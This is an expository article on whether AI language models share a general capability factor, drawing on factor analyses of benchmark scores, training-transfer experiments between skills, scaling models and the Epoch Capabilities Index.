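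The best evidence that the general factor's share has fallen comes from the five-benchmark battery, where it was 92 percent among seven models released in the year to March 2024 and 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. Release date could have inflated the 92 percent. Krakauer argues that date cannot explain the difference because models within each period came out so close together, but the first period lasted about a year, during which the fitted line for MATH rose by 34 points. *One Capability or Many?* found a share of 79.4 percent using scores from July 2026, which suggests that the general factor was still strong then. It may have weakened a little since early 2024, but there is no good evidence that it has collapsed.

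### Removing the effect of size

Kearns adjusted for size instead of date, using the Open LLM Leaderboard's results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They include detecting sarcasm, interpreting logical formulas and keeping track of objects as they change places. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−*α*(log *n* − *β*)])

Here *n* is the number of parameters and *c* is the score that guessing would give. The curve is halfway between guessing and a perfect score when log *n* equals *β*, and *α* determines how steeply it rises. Curves that predict performance from model size or training computation are examples of scaling laws.

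Removing the part of each score that the curve predicted lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula in the previous section, the first component explained at least 66 percent of the variance before the adjustment and at least 51 percent after it, so the tasks still had a good deal in common.

Size explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the task, so size alone cannot make two tasks correlate at more than about 0.52. The average correlation was 0.64, so something besides the number of parameters must connect the scores. This could still be scale in a broader sense, because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text.

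Kearns then proposed a model that combines factor analysis with the effect of size. It assumes five capabilities, each of which depends partly on size:

capability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + a part specific to the AI model

transformed score = the sum of each capability times its loading + error

The transformation is essentially log[(score − *c*)/(1 − score)], where *c* is the score expected from guessing. It turns the S-shaped relation between score and size into a straight line, and a score halfway between guessing and perfection becomes 0. Kearns compared four versions of the model, with or without the transformation and with or without the effect of size.

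| Scores | Includes size? | RMSEA | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | Not reported |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

All four versions fitted acceptably by the usual standards. Transforming the scores clearly improved the fit. Including model size slightly worsened the fit by RMSEA but improved two measures that penalise complexity.

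Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first version was "illusory" because it mostly reflected size. The table does not support this very well. The dominant factor splits up once the scores are transformed, whether or not the model includes size. The split also does not show that the general factor disappeared, because the model lets its factors correlate, and a general tendency can reappear in those correlations, as it did for the body measurements. Size also explained only 47 percent of the variance in the original dominant factor.

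Kearns also tested how well each approach predicted scores on a task left out of the main analysis. Each approach learned from the lowest 80 percent of scores on that task and then predicted the highest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the combined model and 1.47 for a method based on principal components. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from a single task.

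Predictions from size alone did much worse, with an average squared error of 3.56. The tasks therefore share information about AI models that model size doesn't provide, which is another reason to doubt that the general factor is just a measure of size.

### Confounder or common cause?

A confounder makes two things correlate without either affecting the other. Release date looks like one, because a date cannot make a model good at anything. Suppose one team at a company improves its models' mathematics while another improves their coding, using different data and methods. Both scores will rise with each release and correlate strongly, even if only the company's release schedule connects them. Adjusting for date would correctly remove this correlation. Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support this view by showing that part of the improvement over time comes from preparation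 for particular kinds of test.

If more computation during training improves almost every skill, it is a common cause of the scores. Newer models have usually been trained with more computation, so adjusting for release date removes much of its effect. Weaker correlations after that adjustment would therefore not show that the skills have little in common.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) offer good evidence for a common cause in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark and tested them again. Two benchmarks typically ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time before the extra training and about 88 percent of the time afterwards.

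When the models had equal preparation for the tests, the first component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 percent. This suggests that uneven preparation was not the main source of the general factor, because equal preparation should then have weakened it. The component tracked the amount of computation used in training both before and after this change. Within Alibaba's Qwen family of models, the share reached 93 percent, which is less surprising because models in one family have similar training data and methods and differ mainly in scale.

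Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For models without instruction tuning, the ranking on this measure before the extra training agreed with the benchmark ranking after it on about 89 percent of model pairs. This fits the suggestion in the first section that the general factor largely reflects how well a model has learned to predict text.

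*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The first component rose clearly with training computation, while the second and third barely changed. According to the paper, trends on this leaderboard also depend on which models people submit and how developers target the benchmarks.

Training computation is therefore probably a common cause of benchmark scores, while release date reflects both computation and separate improvements made over the same period. If so, Krakauer's 90 percent probably overstates how much the skills have in common, because it includes those separate improvements. The adjusted figure of 77 percent could understate it, because the adjustment also removes some of the effect of computation.

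Like years of schooling, training computation could be a common cause of many scores without being causal *g*, which is a property of the mind itself. Pupils with more schooling tend to be better at reading, arithmetic and geography, but they may have learned each subject separately. More training could likewise improve thousands of separate skills, as in Thomson's model, or strengthen one ability that all the tasks use, and benchmark scores would correlate in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to train a model on one narrow skill and see which of its other skills change.

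## Whether machine skills help one another during training

Several groups have trained AI models on one skill and measured the effect on other skills. Their results are relevant to all three explanations of the positive manifold.

Training computation is probably a common cause (see the previous section), and better training text could be another. Subskills that many tasks use, such as keeping track of intermediate results, would be overlapping components. The counterpart of mutualism is transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. Transfer would be a positive entry in *M*, the mutualism model's table of couplings. Interference, in which training on one task worsens performance on another, would be a negative entry.

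Kearns comes close to treating scale as a common cause. The parallels with Thomson's overlapping components and van der Maas's mutualism are inferences from how the theories work. Researchers who study transfer mostly want to improve training and did not set out to test either theory.

The parallel with mutualism is also loose. If training on extra mathematics problems immediately improves a model's coding, it may simply have trained components that coding also uses. As in the studies of children, better evidence for mutualism would be that the model then learns faster from later coding examples.

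### Skills as many discrete units

The closest thing to Thomson's theory in machine learning is the quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. It assumes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, that the network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently needed quanta first.

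Suppose that the *k*-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+*α*). A model that has learned the first *n* still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the rest. Its avoidable loss (loss measures how badly a model predicts text) is therefore proportional to

Σ *k*^−(1+*α*), summed over all *k* > *n*, which is roughly *n*^−*α*/*α*

If *α* is 0.1, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the avoidable loss by about 21 percent. Many all-or-nothing steps add up to the smooth curve researchers see when they make models larger. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that *n* depends on both model size and the amount of distinct text, because repeating the same text does not supply new rare skills.

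In Thomson's model, people's levels on the components are independent of one another. Quanta are not independent in this way if every AI model learns them in the same order. A model with 2,000 quanta then has all those that a model with 1,000 has, and does at least as well on every test. Scores on two tests would therefore rise together even if the tests had no quanta in common. In this pure form, the theory has thousands of separate components but only one dimension, which is how many quanta a model has learned. Overlap between tests matters only if models learn quanta in different orders, for example because their training data differ.

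Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared the order in which different language models learn skills. They followed nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through training on 91 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running". One model was trained largely on code and another largely on ordinary language. The orders in which any two models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks correlated at 0.81 on average, and never below 0.64. But the agreement disappeared when the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score.

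Some tasks combined others, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. Models usually learned the combined tasks after the tasks they were made of. Liu and colleagues criticise the quantization model for typically treating skills as independent, which leaves out this kind of dependence.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build the dependence in. A network that has to compute *x*⁸ will find it easier once it can square a number, because it can then square three times. In their version,

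time to learn a quantum ∝ difficulty given what the model already knows / how often the quantum is needed

Learning one unit, a very small skill, can therefore speed up the learning of another. This coupling runs from the simpler skill to the one built on it. Full mutualism would also require the more complex skill to help the simpler one.

A network was trained on 64 small logic tasks that appeared with different frequencies. Its error on each task fell suddenly, but its average error fell smoothly, over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single task. The network tended to learn the more frequent tasks earlier. In a version where some tasks built on others, it learned the basic tasks first when both kinds were about equally common. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them directly, without first learning the basic tasks they were supposed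 to build on. The mix of training tasks can therefore determine whether one skill helps with another.

Other work supports the idea of many components more than the idea of sudden learning. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for the frequency of subtasks, as the theory requires, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

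Some evidence also points to shared components within a single model. *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024) compared the parts of a network involved in different grammatical tasks at nine points during training. These parts grew and increasingly overlapped. Thomson's model would predict some of this overlap from the growth alone, since two larger random selections from the same pool share more members.

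### Adding code to the training text

Developers often train language models on computer code even when the models aren't meant to write programs, partly because they believe code improves reasoning. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested this by training six small models from scratch on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The share of code ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and ordinary text made up the rest.

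| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Compared with training on no code, including a little code improved reasoning slightly, but knowledge of the world fell as code replaced the text that contained it.

The order of training mattered too. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text was 8.8 percent better at reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. It had seen only about half as much text, so learning code first may have helped it learn more from the text, as mutualism would predict. But the code may also have trained reasoning directly. The code-first model's world knowledge was about 14 percent worse, by the paper's figures.

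*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about code. It compared models trained with and without standalone programs for the same total amount of training. The model trained with programs scored 14.38 percent lower on mathematics overall. It did about as well on grade-school problems but 22.64 percent worse on the competition problems in MATH. The definition of code may explain much of the disagreement. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web markup as code, and markup contains a lot of ordinary language, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs and kept mixtures of code and explanation in both training sets.

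Training on mathematics data raised scores by 37.11 percent on CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, but lowered them by 17.30 percent on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does. The benefit to competitive programming was not mutual, since training on programs hurt mathematics performance.

Zhao and colleagues call such losses "negative coupling", but they are not clean estimates of a negative entry in *M*. When the researchers removed programs from the training data, they replaced them with more of everything else, including mathematics, so the model trained on programs was worse at mathematics at least partly because it had trained on less of it. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) addresses this by comparing a "competitive" design, in which code replaces text, with an "additive" one, in which the amount of text stays fixed.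 The additive design comes closer to measuring whether one skill harms another, although it also gives some models more training in total.

### Training on one subject after pretraining

After pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, developers often train it further on particular skills. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own solutions and reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

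Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both methods on copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same mathematics problems.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
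| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting made-up content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies became far better at mathematics and clearly better at science. The copy trained by imitation became much worse at following instructions and somewhat worse at coding, while the other copy improved at both. Whether learning mathematics helps or harms coding therefore depends on how the model learned it. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also reports that gains carried over to other mathematics benchmarks with reinforcement learning but not with imitation.

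HaluEval's questions call for a yes or a no, so guessing would score about 50. A model that scored 2.3 had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form rather than lost the underlying ability. This kind of forgetting still makes the model less useful.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, came closer to measuring a full table of couplings. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each of four subjects (mathematics, science, logic and puzzles), with 5,000 problems per subject. They then tested every copy on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

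| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

All twelve effects on untrained subjects are positive, which is consistent with mutualism, but mathematics improved about as much after training on logic as after training on mathematics itself. If almost any training produces the same gain, a special coupling from logic to mathematics is a poor explanation for it. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and that reinforcement learning on any subject brings out that knowledge, which would be closer to a common cause than to mutualism.

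*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar result for coding. Scores on the programming test HumanEval rose by 24.4 points after training on mathematics, 25.7 after training on questions from the web, and 23.8 after training on chat, even though the mathematics and web questions included almost no programming.

Some of the gains may also come from learning how to answer. The copies started at between 8 and 11 percent on the science questions, although guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. The copy trained on mathematics reached only 19.6 percent, still below chance, so its gain is little evidence that it had learned science. Learning how to answer does not explain all transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* analysed errors on a mathematics test and found that faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 percent of answers to about 20 percent, while correct reasoning with a badly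 formatted answer was rare even before training.

Transfer looks much weaker in a model that has already had this kind of training. *CARE-RL* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, which its developer had already trained to reason and follow instructions. Further training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 8.2 points but lowered chat by 0.9 and instruction following by 1.1. Training on instruction following lowered mathematics and chat by similar amounts. Chat training raised instruction following by 2.0 points and lowered mathematics by 1.9. The big positive effects in the table above may therefore come largely from a model's first round of reinforcement learning, whatever its subject.

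Even so, practice in several subjects can help. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on six subjects. A model trained on all six did better on every subject than a model trained on that subject alone. Each subject supplied at most 1,000 problems, so the mixed model had roughly as much practice in each subject as the single-subject model, plus practice in the other five. The benefits were uneven. Training on questions about tables improved simulation (working out what a program will do) by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics improved it by 5.0.

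### Forgetting, and the order of lessons

The order of training is a better test of mutualism than immediate transfer. If skills help one another grow, a model already trained on science should do better when it is then trained on mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained models on one subject and then another, and compared them with models trained only on the second.

Prior training in another subject raised the final score in five of the twelve combinations and lowered it in seven, with an average change of −1.2 points. Mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 points, but science before mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 5.0. Many of the differences are too small to interpret, and a model could have learned faster at first without reaching a higher final score. But there were immediate gains in all twelve cases, and if they reflected mutualism, we would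 expect earlier training to at least tend to help later training.

Training in a second subject also lowered the score in the first in nine of the twelve combinations. The worst drop was in science, from 38.3 to 25.4 percent after training in mathematics. The same mathematics training had raised science by 9.0 points in an untrained copy. The coupling from mathematics to science therefore changed sign depending on the model's starting point, so no single number in *M* could describe it.

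Interference can arise because a habit that works in one task fails in another. *Gym-V* (2026), which trained models on visual tasks and games, traces its worst cases to a default strategy of this kind. Limited capacity is another cause. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) studied it in languages instead of skills, comparing a model trained on one language with one that divided its training equally between two. If the single-language model reaches a certain level after 42 billion tokens, the bilingual model should need 84 billion if the languages neither help nor hinder each other. If it needs only 63 billion, its transfer score is (84 − 63)/42 = 0.5. If it needs more than 84 billion, the score is negative.

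The study measured how much training on one language helps with another for 80 pairs, and estimated the rest of a table of 38 languages. The score from language A to language B was almost unrelated to the score from B to A (a correlation of −0.11), although closely related pairs such as French and Spanish tended to help each other about equally. Adding languages made a model slightly worse at each one, but less so when the model was larger. To serve four times as many languages without loss, a model would need to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text, which is 32 percent less text per language. The model must be larger because the languages share its limited capacity, but it needs less text per language because some of what it learns from one applies to others.

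### Why finished models cannot show this

Developers choose nearly everything a model learns from. Code made up 4.5 percent of the training mix for Meta's Llama 2 and 17 percent for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi and colleagues. If developers add code because they believe it improves reasoning, and improve the rest of the training at the same time, coding and reasoning scores will rise together even if the added code does nothing for reasoning.

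The high correlations in benchmark studies are compatible with a great deal of interference between skills inside each model, and equally compatible with strong mutual help. Suppose a small model scores 40 in both coding and mathematics, and a large one scores 80 in both. The large model's developer then moves some of its training from mathematics to code, and it now scores 85 in coding and 75 in mathematics. The scores still rise together across the two models, but within the large model one rose as the other fell. Adjusting the scores for size or date would not settle whether the skills help or interfere with one another.

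### An experiment to estimate the couplings

A researcher could estimate a model's *M* by starting from one checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The checkpoint should already be able to answer every test in the right format. For ten skills, the researcher would make eleven copies of it and give them all the same ordinary training. Ten copies would also get extra training, each in a different skill, while the eleventh would get the same amount of extra training on a general mix. Subtracting the eleventh copy's gains from the others' would remove the effect of training for longer.

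The simplest estimate of the coupling from skill *j* to skill *i* is the gain in *i* divided by the gain in *j* after lessons in *j*. Call this ratio *R*ᵢⱼ. It includes indirect help. If each point gained in mathematics adds 0.5 points to coding, and each point in coding adds 0.4 to planning, then mathematics lessons raise planning by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points per point even without a direct coupling. If the skills have settled at the levels described by the mutualism model, the whole table of ratios gives the direct couplings:

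*M*ᵢⱼ = −(*R*⁻¹)ᵢⱼ / (*R*⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

In this example, the formula correctly gives zero for the direct coupling from mathematics to planning.

The calculation assumes that mathematics lessons train only mathematics. If they also train components that planning uses, the result will combine the effects of shared components and mutual help. To separate these effects, the researcher would give every copy identical planning lessons and see which improved fastest. Faster learning would support mutualism, while an immediate gain in planning without faster learning would point to shared components. If lessons in any subject raised all the other skills in nearly the same proportions, a common cause would better explain the pattern.

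With three repeats to average out chance, the first stage would take 33 training runs and the second 330, so researchers would probably have to use small models. Yang, Liu and colleagues describe a cheaper approximation. A gradient is the direction in which changing the network's parameters would most increase its loss on a task, and training takes small steps the opposite way. For a small step of size *η* on task *i*,

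change in loss on task *j* ≈ −*η* × (gradient for *i* · gradient for *j*)

where the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, practice on one task also reduces errors on the other.

This product is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that mathematics helps science more than science helps mathematics, and it describes only the next small step. In their own experiments, gradients for mathematics and coding aligned poorly with those for the other subjects, yet reducing the share of training given to mathematics and coding still improved most scores in those two subjects. Researchers would therefore still need to run the full experiment and repeat it from several checkpoints, because a coupling can change sign as a model learns.

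## What a single capability score predicts and misses

Researchers rarely test models from different years on the same benchmarks. Hardly anyone still gives new models the grade-school maths problems that challenged models in 2021, and a 2021 model would score zero on today's research-level problems. Comparing models' average scores would therefore mean comparing results on different benchmarks. A capability index avoids this problem by estimating one number for each model from whichever benchmark results are available.

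The main example here is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its original method.

### The equation behind the index

The method gives each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*α*(*C* − *D*)])

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The curve flattens towards zero far below that point and towards 100 percent far above it.

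The slope determines how quickly scores rise in between. The paper estimates a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, the equation predicts 40 percent for GPT-4 and 66 percent for GPT-5. With a slope of 4, it predicts 17 and 93 percent. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why slopes differ. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark separates models very well within a narrow range of capability and hardly at all outside it. Questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range, but fewer of them are informative about any one model.

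In an invented example of how the method joins benchmarks, model P was tested only on an easy benchmark, R only on a hard one, and Q on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | – |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | – | 50% |

Let both slopes be 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty be 0. Rearranging the equation gives

*C* − *D* = log[score / (1 − score)]

which is about 1 for a score of 73 percent, 2 for 88 percent, −1 for 27 percent and 0 for 50 percent. P therefore has a capability of 1 and Q a capability of 2. Since Q falls one unit short of the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is 3, and so is R's capability. P and R have no test in common, but Q has put them on one scale. The equation also fills the gaps in the table, with 12 percent for P on the hard benchmark and 95 percent for R on the easy one.

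The link works only if Q's scores on both benchmarks reflect the same capability. If Q were unusually good at the easy benchmark's subject, its estimated capability would be too high, which would also make the estimates of the hard benchmark's difficulty and R's capability too high.

Real data have many such links, which limits how much any one of them can distort the results. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores. It then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the paper fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0. It also fixed WinoGrande's slope at 1.

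For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes one unit in the paper equal to about 24 index points. A score means nothing on its own, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes, but differences between models are meaningful. The newer version described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* also gives each model a range of plausible values. In data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These intervals mostly overlap, so the 0.8-point difference is not a good reason to choose one model over the other.

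The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. The paper's collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any model's abilities.

### How well one number predicts

Capability, difficulty and slope together explained an average of 71 percent of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the index predicts scores, because it was estimated from the same scores.

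A better check uses a measure from outside the 38 benchmarks. The evaluation organisation METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the capability score, using about 60 percent of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The capability score explained 85 percent of the variance. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, explained 75 percent, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. One benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 97 percent, but on only about ten models. A score that combines many benchmarks seems to predict METR's results better than a typical single benchmark does.

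Still, the paper acknowledges that its central assumption, that one number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, "is of course not the case". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If one number fully captured a model's capabilities, these errors would be random and unrelated to which company made the model.

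### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a pattern in what the index leaves out. He ran a principal component analysis on its underlying data, keeping benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. He filled in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models.

The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks Burnham listed. The second had large positive weights on tests in which a model operates software or plays a factory-building game, and large negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham described it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

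The second component was only borderline in parallel analysis, so it could be mostly noise. But noise would be unlikely to separate models by manufacturer, and the pattern matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. In later data, reported in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude's advantage in software persisted through most generations. Its shortfall in maths may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index in maths.

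Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, which corresponds to causal *g*, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Burnham takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, since a company that concentrated on coding agents did not also get exceptional mathematical ability. The training experiments in the previous section suggest something in between, because practice in one subject often helped with others, but much less reliably once a model had already had such training.

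Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, such as maths and coding. These figures are weaker evidence for a common factor than they look. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with few results spread over a long period will show higher correlations. Some pairs also had as few as five models in common, and with five models, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more comes up by chance about 12 percent of the time.

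### Twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations

In *One Capability or Many?*, published in August 2026, Louis Yiven Zhu tested whether one number is enough to describe the capability of current models. He used a snapshot from 6 July 2026 of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where one company runs every test the same way. Each row is a model configuration, so a model that can reason briefly or at length may appear more than once. Of the 548 configurations, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks he used.

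Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. One, GDPval, consists of tasks from a range of occupations. The other eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure anything the others do not. He fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis.

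The general factor was very strong. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component captured 79.4 percent of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 for random data of the same shape. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 for random data, so parallel analysis kept one factor.

Release date explained about half of the variance in models' scores on the leading factor. Zhu extracted three factors to measure the effect of date adjustment, because a factor extracted alone always accounts for 100 percent of the common variance. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. That drop of 14.9 points just missed his threshold of 15, and he reported the hypothesis as failed. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a cut of almost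 half. With one row per underlying model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

After the adjustment, parallel analysis again kept a single factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but the three were strongly correlated and the loadings were uncertain. By the structural test, the economic benchmarks measured much the same thing as the rest.

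To test the fourth hypothesis, which was about prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Zhu recalculated the factors for each split of the data so that the hidden scores could not influence them.

| Predictors | Variance explained in hidden economic scores |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 45.9% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77.1% |
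| Three factors | 80.8% |
| Three factors, timing and size | 80.0% |

The three factors predicted scores on the four economic benchmarks better than the average did, reducing mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks individually. It was about as large for the eight other benchmarks, so a single average leaves out information that helps predict scores across the whole battery, not only on economic tasks.

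However, this result depends on the prediction method. In Zhu's analysis, the three factors predicted better than the average with two linear methods, which add up weighted predictors, but worse with two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits. The tree methods made larger errors overall, and with 96 rows they probably had too little data to use extra predictors well. That is a reason to trust the linear result more, but the three factors' advantage is still not robust.

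It is also unclear how much of the gain requires more than one dimension. An average weights every benchmark equally, so a single index with better weights might have closed part of the gap. The first of the three factors explained only 11 percent of the variance on its own, but it is no longer a general factor after rotation, so this result is little evidence of how a well-weighted index would do. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. He acknowledges that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test.

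The most important gap in Zhu's analysis may be vision. Zhu had to leave out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. Claudiness depends partly on the contrast between agentic tasks and vision, so the remaining benchmarks could not have fully captured it.

### Why the two tests can disagree

The structural and predictive tests had different results because they require different amounts of evidence. With 96 rows and 12 benchmarks, parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it explains more than 1.57 times the variance of a single benchmark. A predictive test requires only a small, consistent reduction in error.

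Suppose twelve benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.75, except for the four economic ones, which correlate with each other at 0.90. The first component has an eigenvalue of 9.4 and captures 78 percent of the variance. The component that separates the economic benchmarks from the others has an eigenvalue of only 0.54, so parallel analysis would discard it. But the average of the other eleven benchmarks explains 80 percent of the variance in an economic benchmark. Using two averages instead, one for the three remaining economic benchmarks and one for the other eight, raises this to 87 percent. Someone who needs to predict economic performance should therefore use both averages, even though parallel analysis supports only one factor.

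Zhu recommends running both tests on any new benchmark. If a benchmark passes only the predictive test, a single index misses something it shares with other benchmarks, but the shared part is too small to count as a separate factor. A benchmark that fails both tests mostly measures the general progress that existing benchmarks already measure.

An index that explains 81 percent of the variance is only slightly more useful for choosing between two models than one that explains 77 percent. If scores follow bell curves, the first picks the better of two random models on a hidden benchmark about 86 percent of the time, and the second does so about 84 percent of the time. The size of the gap between the models matters much more. The higher-ranked model scores higher on the hidden benchmark about 90 percent of the time when the two differ by one standard deviation on the index, but only about 63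 percent of the time when they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The index therefore helps least when buyers are comparing a few leading models released within months of each other, which is usually the choice they face.

### A check against real work

Benchmarks are alike in ways that jobs are not, since most have short instructions and answers that a computer can grade. Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results as it would an employee's. A score is the percentage of grading criteria that the result met, and 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

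*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the October results with 65 percent each. They were also close on the capability index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts Fable 5.1 at 166, so estimates for one model can differ by as much as the gap between the two models.

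The next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the index. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task.

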